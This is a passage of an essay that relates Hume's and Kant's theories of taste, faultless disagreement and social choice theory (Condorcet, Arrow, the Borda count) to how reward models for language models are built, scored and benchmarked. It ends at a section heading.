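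One objection to Hume is that he defines good poems as the ones good critics approve of, and then identifies good critics by their approval of good poems. Hume gives some grounds for this objection when he says that the best way to recognise a delicate taste is to test it against works that many nations and ages have admired. A developer who hires only poetry judges who rank sample poems "correctly" faces the same problem, since someone had to decide which ranking was correct.

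Hume replies that a critic's qualifications are "questions of fact, not of sentiment". A developer can find out whether a candidate has read much verse, whether she knows the author, and whether she notices when someone changes a word in a poem. The developer doesn't need to decide first which poems are good.

The admired models don't have to be chosen by the critics. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome, and two thousand years later he still pleased them in Paris and London. Given that historical fact, someone can start from works that have lasted, find readers who respond to them, and trust those readers about new poems. This avoids the circularity, but it depends on survival being a good sign of merit. Schools and empires kept some poets in circulation, and a poem that nobody copied had no chance to please later readers. Hume believed that authority and prejudice could produce only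 temporary fame, but that claim is hard to check for works that have disappeared.

The story of the key has a more serious limitation. The key proves that the kinsmen detected leather and iron, but it doesn't prove that a trace of leather makes wine worse. Similarly, a reader may agree with a critic that the couplets force a rhyme in the third line and still not mind. Hume answers that everyone would want a finer taste, because it gives access to "the finest and most innocent enjoyments". That is a reason to cultivate a finer taste, but it doesn't show that a reader who is happy with forced rhymes has made a mistake.

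### How steady real experts are

If the critics' qualities are matters of fact, researchers can test people who claim to have them. Between 2005 and 2008, Robert Hodgson tested judges at the California State Fair's wine competition by including three samples from the same bottle among the wines they scored in a session. About one judge in ten scored all three samples within a single medal group. Another tenth sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked.

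These results differ from ordinary disagreement about taste. Two judges who score a wine differently may both be right by their own tastes, but if one judge gives the same wine a bronze and a gold within an hour, at least one of the scores is probably a mistake on any theory of taste, since his taste is unlikely to have changed that fast.

Hume could accept this evidence. He said that true judges were rare and that the smallest disturbance could upset their response, and tasting twenty wines is a disturbance. Reading poems doesn't dull the senses as tasting wine does, so readers may judge more consistently. But the study shows that a place on a judging panel is weak evidence of a steady taste. A developer can check how consistent her own judges are by showing them some pairs twice.

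### Kant's demand for agreement

Kant argued in 1790 that someone who calls a poem beautiful speaks for everyone, while someone who says that canary wine is nice speaks only for himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) stresses that the person who calls the poem beautiful demands that others agree, rather than predicting that they will, and thinks they lack taste if they don't. He could therefore be right even if most people disagreed. Expertise about food is different, because a good cook knows what will please most people, and most people's tastes in food can't be wrong.

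Nobody can prove to someone else that a poem is beautiful. Fileva (2007), in *Communicability of Pleasure and Normativity of Taste in Kant's Third Critique*, sets out Kant's reasons for thinking so. People refuse to be argued into finding something beautiful and insist on looking for themselves. Nobody can teach a reliable method for making beautiful things the way a carpenter can teach someone to make tables. And people take pleasure in a thing's beauty, but not in merely recognizing that a thing fits a concept such as "round".

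If Kant is right, a reader who dislikes the couplets can't learn that they are beautiful from a reward model's scores of 1.2 for them and 0.4 for the looser poem. A model with a good record may give her a reason to read the couplets again, but she has to do that before she reaches her own verdict.

Kant's position also affects rubrics for poems. Many philosophers of art accept that there are no laws of taste, meaning no useful generalisations that lead from a work's ordinary features to its beauty. Monroe Beardsley, an exception, proposed that works are good by being unified, intense or complex. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, intensity may always be a merit, but no law determines which words make a poem intense. A rubric that awards points for "emotional resonance" likewise doesn't specify which words produce it, so the judge has to read the poem and respond to it.

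Most philosophers hold that a poem can't become more beautiful unless something else about it changes too, such as its words. So there may be a pattern linking a poem's other features to its beauty that a reward model can learn, even if nobody can state it as a rule.

Kant had to explain why anyone is entitled to demand that others agree about a pleasure. He argued that pleasure in beauty comes from the interplay of imagination and understanding and doesn't depend on personal desires. All human beings have both faculties, so all should be able to feel this pleasure. The encyclopedia calls this explanation highly controversial and not very plausible. It suggests keeping Kant's question, how a judgement based on pleasure can be correct, and looking for another answer.

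Fileva thinks Kant was right to treat judgements of taste as valid or invalid but wrong to require a pleasure that everyone can share. She finds most of Mozart too light-hearted, but she doesn't deny that a friend who loves him has excellent taste, because she can imagine the temperament that would enjoy him. She couldn't say the same of someone who preferred the sound of tractors. Her view describes tolerant readers well, but it doesn't rank the goldfish poems, since readers of equally good taste could prefer either one.

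Kant may also have misdescribed what people claim when they call something beautiful. Some philosophers have surveyed people and found that many deny that judgements of beauty can be correct. Defenders of Kant reply that people are bad at describing their own practice, like students who call all moral views equally correct and then condemn intolerance. That is plausible, but if defenders set aside what people say about their judgements, they need other evidence of what people mean by them.

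### When neither reader seems mistaken

Suppose Ana thinks the couplets are better and Ben thinks they aren't. Both have read the poems carefully and know a lot of poetry. They contradict each other, yet neither seems to have made a mistake. Philosophers call this a faultless disagreement. According to Cohnitz and Marques in *Disagreements*, a common inference from such cases is that if disagreements about a subject are faultless, there are no objective truths about it.

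Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) gives a short proof that no disagreement can be faultless:

1. If the couplets are better, Ben believes something untrue.
2. If the couplets are not better, Ana believes something untrue.
3. Anyone who believes something untrue has made a mistake.
4. So Ana or Ben has made a mistake.

Each step looks obvious, so anyone who thinks Ana and Ben are both blameless has to find an error in the proof or explain in another way why they seem blameless.

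#### Hidden reference to the speaker

Perhaps Ana means only that she prefers the couplets, and Ben means that he doesn't. Both statements can be true, just as "I am hungry" can be true when Ana says it and false when Ben does. In other versions of this view, speakers are describing the taste of their group, or of the experts their society recognises. The view still has defenders, including Zakkou, in a book also called *Faultless Disagreement*.

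The drawback is that Ana and Ben no longer contradict each other. Kölbel adds a problem about changes of mind. If Ana rereads the poems on Wednesday and switches sides, she will say that her opinion on Monday was false, but not that she was wrong on Monday about which poem she preferred. If her opinion about the poems were just an opinion about her own preference, she couldn't consistently reject one and keep the other.

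#### Truth relative to a perspective

Kölbel prefers to keep the contradiction and change the rule about mistakes. On his view, a person makes a mistake if she believes something that isn't true from her own perspective. "The couplets are better" is one claim, but it can be true from Ana's perspective and false from Ben's, just as "the shop is open" can be true at noon and false at midnight. Ana may still be wrong from her own perspective if, for example, she has confused the couplets with some other poem. Doses don't become a matter of taste on this view, because under the rules for beliefs about doses, people's perspectives can't differ.

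Peter Lasersohn developed a similar theory in 2005, in which sentences such as "roller coasters are fun" are true or false relative to a judge. The judge is normally the speaker, but a parent can also call a merry-go-round fun from a child's point of view. In John MacFarlane's version, truth depends on the taste of whoever is assessing the claim. When Ana changes her mind, her old claim is false by her new taste, so she should take it back, even though she was entitled to make it on Monday.

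Relativists have to explain why Ana and Ben should care about their disagreement. Kölbel himself accepts that argument helps people pool what they know, and that they argue because they assume one of them is wrong. *Disagreement Relativism and Doxastic Revision* argues that a faultless disagreement never gives either side a reason to reconsider. Yet a reader who learns that everyone she respects prefers the looser poem will often go back to it. A relativist can reply that she suspects she has missed something, in which case the disagreement may not have been faultless. That seems right, but it means that the people disagreeing can't tell whether their disagreement is faultless.

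#### A dispute over which standard to use

David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have argued that people can disagree even when they mean different things by a word. Two sports fans may know every fact about the racehorse Secretariat and still argue about whether he was an athlete. They are arguing about how to use "athlete", which can matter, for instance when a magazine is listing the century's greatest athletes. Likewise, Ana may use "better" to mean more polished and Ben may use it to mean wittier, while each presses the other to switch standards.

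This fits a poetry competition, or a team that has to write one rubric, because the group needs a common standard. It fits less well when two strangers argue about a poem and nothing depends on the result. It also leads back to the evaluative question of which standard to use. Ana or Ben may be mistaken about that, or their disagreement may again be faultless.

#### Someone is mistaken

A realist accepts the proof and concludes that either Ana or Ben is wrong about whether the couplets are better, though perhaps nobody will ever find out which. This view is simple, but Kölbel objects that it ignores the difference between poems and matters such as the number of people in a room, where people who disagree clearly should count again.

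A more moderate realist says that one of the two people who disagree believes something false but isn't to blame for it. Crispin Wright once held a view of this kind, as Davis explains in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*. *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement* (Hu, 2020) defends a new version in which both people follow the norms for forming beliefs. Kölbel finds it puzzling that someone with all the relevant information and no flaw in her reasoning could still reach a false conclusion. If the evidence wasn't enough, he thinks, she should have withheld judgement, and perhaps many readers of the goldfish poems should too.

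Kölbel argues that expressivists can't avoid the proof by denying that Ana and Ben are describing anything. If expressivists follow Ayer, Ana and Ben merely have different feelings and don't disagree about value. If they follow Blackburn and rebuild ordinary logic for attitudes, the proof works again without the word "true", because they will accept that it is a mistake to judge the couplets better if they aren't. Blackburn's followers could calmly accept the conclusion and say that when Ana calls Ben mistaken, she is rejecting his preference from the standpoint of her own.

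The accounts give different answers about a reward model that scores the couplets higher:

| Account | What Ana and Ben are doing | Has either made a mistake? | When the model's verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden reference | Stating their own preferences | No, if they know what they prefer | When the people it refers to don't prefer the couplets |
| Relative truth | Contradicting each other | No, if each is right from their own perspective | From the perspective of anyone whose taste favours the looser poem |
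| Dispute over standards | Pressing for different standards | Not about the poems, but perhaps about the standard | When it misapplies its standard, or people should use another |
| Realism | Contradicting each other | Yes, one of them | When the couplets aren't better, whatever anyone prefers |

On the hidden-reference account, a developer has to specify whose preferences she means before anyone can check the verdict. On the relativist account, users with different tastes can assess the same verdict differently without misreading it. Philosophers split almost evenly in the PhilPapers survey over whether aesthetic value is objective, so a developer can't treat any of these accounts as settled.

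### WritingPreferenceBench

A developer can still test whether a reward model agrees with particular readers. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for this, WritingPreferenceBench, first released in 2025. It contains 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese. Two writing teachers drafted tasks in 51 categories, such as a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, and 20 language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter discarded about 15 percent of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the task, so that the remaining pairs would differ in quality but not in correctness.

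Eleven annotators, four working in English and seven in Chinese, then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the text was creative and fit to publish, a 2 meant it was competent but predictable, and a 1 meant it was formulaic. The annotators had passed a test in criticising texts and taken eight hours of training, including 50 practice examples with agreed scores. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the texts didn't differ greatly in length or some other distracting feature.

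Ying and colleagues report that ordinary reward models, which return a single score, agreed with the annotators on 52.7 percent of pairs on average. Guessing would give 50. Such models can reach 95 percent on RewardBench, a general test that emphasises safety, factual errors and instruction-following. The researchers conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors and have learned little about creativity or style. They contrast this with 81.8 percent for models that write out their reasons before choosing. The full results are less tidy:

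| Model | Writes reasons first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The 81.8 percent is one model's score in one language. The three models that write reasons average about 65 percent over both languages, which puts them 12 points ahead of the others, not 29. The two smaller of these three have the same number of parameters but differ by 25 points in English, so writing reasons can't be the whole explanation. Ying and colleagues also tested 14 general-purpose language models as judges and found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and agreement with the annotators. OpenAI's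 o3, which reasons at length, scored 48.1 percent in English, while the simpler Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7.

RM-Mistral-7B, one of the four single-score models, did much better than their average suggests. It scored 62.6 percent, while a model that guessed on 1,200 pairs would nearly always score between 47 and 53 percent. It also beat chance in Chinese. AceMath, another of the four, comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so its poor results on fiction are weak evidence about reward models built for general use.

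There also seems to be an error in the published table. AceMath and Skywork-Gemma have identical English results in seven of the eight genres and the same average, and they differ by one point in the remaining genre. Two unrelated models are unlikely to match this closely, so one row is probably a copy of the other. Ying and colleagues use the Skywork result to argue that larger reward models are no better at this task. If the Skywork row is the copy, only the Chinese results support that argument.

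They also emphasise that models' accuracy varies widely between genres, from 18.2 to 81.8 percent. Both figures come from Chinese poetry, where almost every result is a multiple of one eleventh. This suggests there were about 11 pairs, and that the worst model got two right and the best single-score model got nine. Someone who guessed would get two or fewer right about 3 percent of the time, so one such result among 21 models is not very surprising.

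#### What the annotators' choices represent

The condition that two of three annotators agree excludes a pair only when at least one of them gives a tie, because if all three pick a side, two must pick the same one. Requiring a minimum difference in scores removes more close calls. But it also removes many of the cases people have in mind when they say there is no disputing about taste, and it might well have removed the goldfish poems.

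Some of the remaining pairs may not be about taste. The annotators could give a 1 to a text in the wrong language or one with awkward wording, and the typical rejected text in Chinese got a 1. The benchmark also includes meeting minutes and product manuals. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are much closer, at about 960 and 790, so a minority of very long texts accounts for most of the gap. A model that favors long answers could still score higher on the benchmark because of it.

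The more basic problem is that "accuracy" here means agreement with people who had learned a rubric that ranks originality above competent but predictable writing. That standard is respectable, but many readers enjoy a predictable detective story or a poem that rhymes where they expect it to. A reward model trained on such readers' preferences could disagree with the annotators on half the pairs and still predict its own readers well. The low scores show that most of these models predict these annotators poorly. To show that the models can't recognise good writing, Ying and colleagues would need to argue that the annotators' judgments reliably identify it.

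Hume suggests how one might argue that the annotators have good taste. They had some practice, compared many texts and scored them independently, which makes them better candidates for good judges than people who click on whatever they like. However, eight hours is little practice, and the agreed examples serve as the standard, as Homer does in Hume's essay, without having had two thousand years of readers. The argument is also circular if the only evidence for the annotators' good taste is that they learned to agree with the examples.

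The best result still counts against the idea that verdicts on writing are arbitrary. Ying and colleagues used an unmodified RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, and it agreed with the annotators on 23 of what appear to be 25 pairs of English poems. Unless length or some other incidental feature explains the agreement, the annotators' preferences share a pattern with other people's.

The rubric's wording may not capture the pattern. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave about 263 of the pairs to newer language models, with and without a written rubric, and showed them each pair in both orders. With the rubric, GPT-5.2 improved from 52.7 to 57.2 percent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 58.4, and GLM-5.1 fell from 59.1 to 57.8. If the annotators had only been applying stated rules, the rubric should have helped the models more. The models may apply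 words like "original" badly, or the annotators may have learned something from examples that nobody had been able to write down, as Kant would have expected.

### Pictures

Scores for pictures raise the same questions, and they have already shaped what people see. In 2022 LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes image datasets, released a small model that predicts how people would rate an image's appearance on a scale from 1 to 10. LAION had fitted the model to several collections of ratings, including users' ratings of computer-generated images and votes from a website where photographers enter contests and judge each other's work. LAION then used the predicted ratings to select images from its collection of billions. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on images selected this way.

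A high score forecasts that people like these raters would probably enjoy the picture. Contest photographers have practice and have compared many photographs, so Hume might have taken their votes seriously for landscapes and portraits. He would have trusted them less about a devotional painting or a political cartoon, because he thought a good critic has to take the position of the audience the work addresses. The predictor receives only the image, not who made it or for whom. It can therefore give a low score to a cartoon that its readers would find brilliant, because the cartoon lacks what these raters like in a photograph.

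## Choosing whose judgements count and how to combine them

LAION's picture scores reflect the tastes of the people who rated the pictures. Different raters would have produced different scores, and combining the same ratings in a different way might have done so too. Anyone who builds a reward model has to decide whose judgements go into it and what to do when they conflict. Coyne argues that both decisions depend on why the judges' choices should count, and he describes three possible reasons.

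### Three roles for judges

When judges *extend* the designers' judgement, they stand in for designers who don't have time to compare thousands of answers themselves. The judges should choose as the designers would. If the designers disagree with a comparison, they can overrule it, because the judge's only task was to match them.

When judges supply *evidence*, their choices give the designers a reason to change their own minds. The evidence may be about a fact, as when a pharmacist rejects an answer because the dose is toxic, or about what a community believes or prefers. A judge can supply evidence about a community by knowing it well, or just by being part of a representative sample of it.

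When judges exercise *authority*, the designers must follow their choices, right or wrong, because of who the judges are. Coyne compares such judges to a "mini-legislature". Being hired by a company doesn't give judges this authority, but he thinks a group might acquire it if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the designers agree to accept its decisions. The designers still write the questions, which makes the judges' authority seem limited. Coyne answers that governments also set up independent agencies and then let them decide.

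Each role calls for a different procedure:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the designers do | People with the relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random or representative sample of the public |
| What to ask | Which answer best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to produce this? |
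| How to check the judges | Against the designers' own labels, or against each other | Against each other | Neither check is suitable | Neither check is suitable |
| How to combine them | A single label is usually enough | A single label may be enough | Keep the share on each side | Depends on what is fair |

Coyne thinks a developer can't coherently combine authority with extension. If the developer dismisses the judges who disagree with her, those who remain no longer represent the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because the judges would have two different targets. They don't conflict if the developer simply wants whatever is true, or whatever the community thinks, because judges then extend her judgement by tracking that. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Following the philosopher David Estlund, Coyne points out that people have reason to accept a jury's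 verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

### InstructGPT and Anthropic's early work

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They answered the contractors' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also screened applicants partly by agreement with their own labels, with a soft threshold of 75 percent. But they asked applicants how well they could identify speech that different groups would find sensitive, which looks like a search for evidence. Coyne says no coherent mixture explains this. The exception he allows might explain it, if the researchers wanted the model to respect what those groups find sensitive and knew that they couldn't always tell what that was.

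In a paper from the same year, Anthropic described nearly the opposite procedure. Its researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and didn't dismiss people for disagreeing. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for lighter checking. Coyne reads the workers' judgements as evidence, though he notes that the researchers also discussed hard cases with the workers, which mixed in the researchers' views. It is less clear what the judgements were evidence of. People who write sophisticated dialogue may be good at noticing flaws in an answer, but they aren't a representative sample of any community, so their choices are a poor guide to what a community finds harmful.

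Vague instructions make such questions hard to answer afterwards. OpenAI told its contractors to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but didn't specify whether they should apply the company's idea of harm, their own or their society's. If contractors guessed differently, they compared outputs by different standards, and the reward model learned to predict a mixture of those judgements. Coyne also warns that a company may keep control throughout but present its decisions as those of independent experts or the public, so that it appears less responsible for harm than it is.

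### Matching roles to tasks

Coyne recommends different training procedures for different qualities. He wants evidence about facts for the accuracy of a medication dose, because designers know no more about it than suitable judges do. He wants evidence about the community's standards for offensive words from popular songs. He favours extension for whether an assistant should sound excited or neutral, perhaps with some evidence about what customers like. He wants judges with authority to decide whether an assistant should state who won the 2020 American election or refuse to answer.

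Two of these assignments assume that no objective fact settles the matter. Coyne offers no argument for this assumption about style, and it needs one because philosophers disagree about whether aesthetic value is objective. His example makes the assumption look safer than it is because it leaves out what the assistant is replying to. An excited tone is plainly wrong in a reply to someone whose father has just died. A relativist can explain this by the grieving person's standards, and a realist can say that the tone is wrong whatever anyone's standards are, but neither would say that all tones are equally good.

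In the case of offensiveness, people can take offence without good reason. Suppose most people in a town object to an advertisement because it shows an interracial couple. If the community's standard alone determines what is offensive, then the advertisement is offensive. Many people would deny that, because they think a whole town can be wrong about what deserves offence. If they are right, a representative sample may not be the best source of evidence for a developer who wants to know what deserves offence. Coyne himself notes, about harm, that people in the affected position often notice what outsiders miss.

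His recommendations may survive even if the assumption is false. He thinks designers may choose an assistant's style because it is their product. A newspaper's owners likewise have the right to choose its house style, even if they choose badly. In the election case, Coyne grants that there is a fact about who won, but still holds that the public should help decide whether the assistant states it. So whether a question has a correct answer and who is entitled to decide it are separate questions for a developer.

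### Majorities as estimates of the truth

If a developer's chosen judges disagree, she can treat their collective ranking as an estimate of something each judge sees imperfectly. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann say that theorems about the reliability of majorities assume that one of the alternatives is objectively correct, and they contrast this with a purely procedural view of democracy.

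The Marquis de Condorcet published the earliest such theorem in 1785. Suppose three judges must choose between a safe dose and an overdose, each has a 70 percent chance of choosing correctly, and one judge's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

The majority is right 78.4 percent of the time, and with eleven such judges it is right about 92 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2 percent of the time and a majority of eleven about 25 percent. Adding judges makes the result worse in the second case because the majority amplifies whichever tendency the judges have. Parents drawn to the tidy answer with the overdose are judges of this second kind.

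The theorem suggests that a big enough crowd of slightly competent judges is practically infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that this conclusion rests on unjustified premises, because independence and competence tend to conflict. Suppose, for example, that judges are right 80 percent of the time on four fifths of questions, but only 30 percent of the time on the remaining fifth, where a confident tone misleads them. Each judge is still right 70 percent of the time overall, but their mistakes now tend to occur together, and a majority of three is right only 76 percent of the time. A huge crowd gets nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the misleading ones wrong, so its accuracy settles at about 80 percent. Dietrich and Spiekermann defend the weaker conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. In this example, accuracy peaks at just under 81 percent with thirteen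 judges and then falls slightly, but even a huge crowd does better than a single judge.

### Majorities as fair settlements

If the judges are wedding guests who find different jokes offensive, there may be no correct answer for them to estimate. A collective ranking can still be useful as a settlement that people with different tastes have reason to accept. Majority vote is an obvious way to rank two jokes, but with three it can fail to produce a ranking.

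Suppose three judges rank three answers from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each judge is consistent. If "better" names a single quality that all three are trying to detect, at least one of these majorities is mistaken, but if the judges merely like different things, there may be no mistake.

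A Bradley–Terry model can't represent the circle of preferences, because it gives each answer one number and numbers have an order. Each answer wins three of its six comparisons, so training gives all three the same score. The model then predicts an even split for every pair, when the judges actually split two to one. Three answers that judges couldn't tell apart would also get equal scores.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without circles, and set three further conditions:

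- *Unanimity*: if every judge prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- *Independence*: the collective order of A and B depends only on how each judge ranks A against B, and not on where anyone puts C.
- *No dictator*: there is no single judge whose preferences always prevail.

No rule meets all of these conditions. This is easiest to see if the rule must also treat all judges alike and all answers alike. Independence then requires it to treat every two-to-one split the same way. If the majority always wins, the three rankings above produce a circle, and if the minority always wins, they produce the reverse circle. The only other option is to count every such split as a tie. Suppose, then, that two judges rank the answers A, B, C and the third ranks them C, A, B. A ties with C and C ties with B, so A must tie with B, although all three judges prefer A to B. Arrow's own proof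 is harder because, instead of this equal treatment, it assumes only that no judge is a dictator.

Some rules avoid the circle by not returning a ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which pick an answer at random using chosen probabilities. In the circular case, each answer gets a probability of one third, and no rival answer would beat the lottery more often than it lost. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model on this principle without scoring answers. Random selection is an attractive way to choose among jokes or poems, but it doesn't tell a person which answer is better.

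### The voting rule hidden in training

Ordinary reward models rank answers, so they must break one of Arrow's conditions. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that standard training follows an eighteenth-century voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that a judge prefers it to another answer picked at random.

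If the model predicts fewer wins for an answer than it actually had, raising the answer's score lowers the training penalty. Training therefore stops only when each answer's total predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer with more actual wins must end up with a higher score. This result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model free to give any answer any score.

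Suppose three judges rank three answers A, B, C and two judges rank them B, C, A:

| | Chosen over A | Chosen over B | Chosen over C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most judges prefer A to B, but B has the higher average. A Bradley–Terry fit to these figures puts B about 0.31 above A, which predicts that 58 percent of judges would choose B over A, but only 40 percent do. Without C, the fit would have put A ahead by 0.41. Including C reverses the order of A and B, which violates Arrow's independence condition.

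Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. If the judges are all estimating one quality, with some error, their choices about C are useful evidence about A and B. B always beats C and A often loses to it, and this helps to compare A with B just as two chess players' results against other opponents help to compare the players. If the ranking is meant to settle a disagreement between the judges, the three who prefer A can fairly complain that they lost because of an answer that nobody ranked first.

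The complaint is stronger if C is only a slightly worse wording of B. Everyone notices the flaw and prefers B to C, so B gains a unanimous win that has nothing to do with A. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is likely with language models, which often produce the same answer in many wordings. Their correction gives less weight to answers that resemble many others, although somebody then has to decide which answers count as similar.

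Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also rewards dishonesty. The two judges who favour B may really think C is the worst answer. If they had ranked the answers B, A, C, then A would have averaged 80 percent and B 70, and A would have won. They made B win by claiming to prefer C to A. A paid annotator has little reason to do this, but a campaign group might if it knows its comparisons will train a popular assistant.

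Developers can change the rule unintentionally, through a step that looks like tidying the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many replace the judges' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the table, A wins two contests and B wins one, so A now comes first.

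The Borda count respects unanimous preferences, but a real reward model can fail to. The model uses the same parameters to score every answer, so an adjustment that improves the fit on many other comparisons may reverse a pair on which all the judges agree. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can happen when a score is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice, but a developer can't assume that a reward model preserves a consensus just because its training data contained one.

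### Strength of preference

Rankings also leave out how much people care. Suppose 60 percent of users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, while the other 40 percent value A at 0 and B at 10:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent of users | 1 | 0 |
| 40 percent of users | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 0.6 | 4.0 |

Sixty percent of raters pick A and 40 percent pick B, so a Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.41 higher. The 40 percent value B at 10, but their comparisons would be the same if they valued it at 0.1, and A would then have the higher average value.

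Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an assistant that advises school students about college. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students with low incomes. Training on their comparisons makes the assistant mention the grant less, which slightly improves the answers for wealthier students but badly hurts those who need the money. The researchers call the missing information about who is judging *hidden context*. They prove that no method can always rank answers correctly by their average value using pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The usual method does rank them correctly if the hidden differences affect every answer in the same way, but that condition fails here because the grant matters greatly to only a few users.

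The average isn't obviously the right target either. It requires a common scale on which one person's 10 is ten times another's 1, and comparisons don't provide one. It also gives great weight to fanatics, as Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who wants a settlement might instead object that the same 40 percent could lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others, which a permanent minority lacks.

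A developer who does care about averages can choose a training method that limits how much average value is lost. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) studies this loss in the worst case and finds that Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, while RLHF can do much worse. Getting more information from each judge may help too. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, the mix of preferences in a population can be recovered from two comparisons per judge but not from one. The time a judge takes to choose may also indicate how strongly she feels.

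### Reward models for groups

A developer can build raters' disagreements into the reward model instead of settling them all in advance. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to do so. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to questions about gender. Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did, although that figure comes from a regression on ordered categories and probably describes the odds of a higher rating. Training on every individual rating reduced the toxicity of language models' answers about 53 percent more than training on majority votes, possibly in part because the full set contained about three times as many ratings.

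Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a spread of possible scores. They tried it on Anthropic's data, in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. They then tested reward models on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on all the data ranked the harmful answer higher in 25.1 percent of cases. One version of the new model did so in 13.4 percent of cases when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of their spread, and its accuracy about helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. When they used the average score instead, the same model ranked the harmful answer higher in 32.1 percent of cases, which is worse than the ordinary model. The improvement therefore came from the decision to treat disagreement as a warning, which makes sense for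 harm but would penalise a poem that some readers love and others hate.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. If 69 percent of judges prefer A to B, models with about 69 percent of the weight should rank A higher. On four datasets, sets of two to four models matched the judges' shares better than any single model that only picks a winner could. This is a weak comparison, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 69 percent share. The advantage of a set is that each model ranks responses consistently and can be used to train its own assistant. But these rankings needn't match the views of any real group. If judges split evenly over two poems and evenly over two jokes, the pooled figures don't show whether the people who chose the first poem also chose the first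 joke.

Other methods record who made each comparison. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes learning a small set of basic reward functions and representing each judge by her own weighting of them. The resulting personal reward models can serve as a kind of jury. Such models still have to learn what people want, and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that leading reward models do poorly at choosing between two answers that are equally good in general when only one suits the user.

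A developer also has to decide whose preferences the model should predict. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one group 80 percent prefer A, and in the other 20 percent do. A model that reverses these figures is right that half of all people prefer A, but wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Dividing people into more groups exposes such errors, but it leaves fewer judges in each group, which makes the estimates less certain.

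These methods suit the wedding jokes, where the couple may want to know how each side of the family would react, but they are dangerous for the dose. If 69 percent of parents choose the tidy answer with the overdose, a set of reward models that matches them perfectly gives 69 percent of its weight to models that score that answer higher. A personal reward model for one of those parents would score it higher every time. For the dose, a developer needs evidence about the facts, and should treat disagreement between judges as a sign that some of them may be wrong.

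## Checking what the number can and cannot express

After a developer has chosen judges and a way to combine their choices, an ordinary reward model still gives each answer a single number. People may use these numbers to say that one answer scored three times as high as another, that an assistant's average score rose by half a point, or that an answer about medicine scored lower than a poem. Some of these statements depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, so they give us no information about the answers.

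### Order, intervals and ratios

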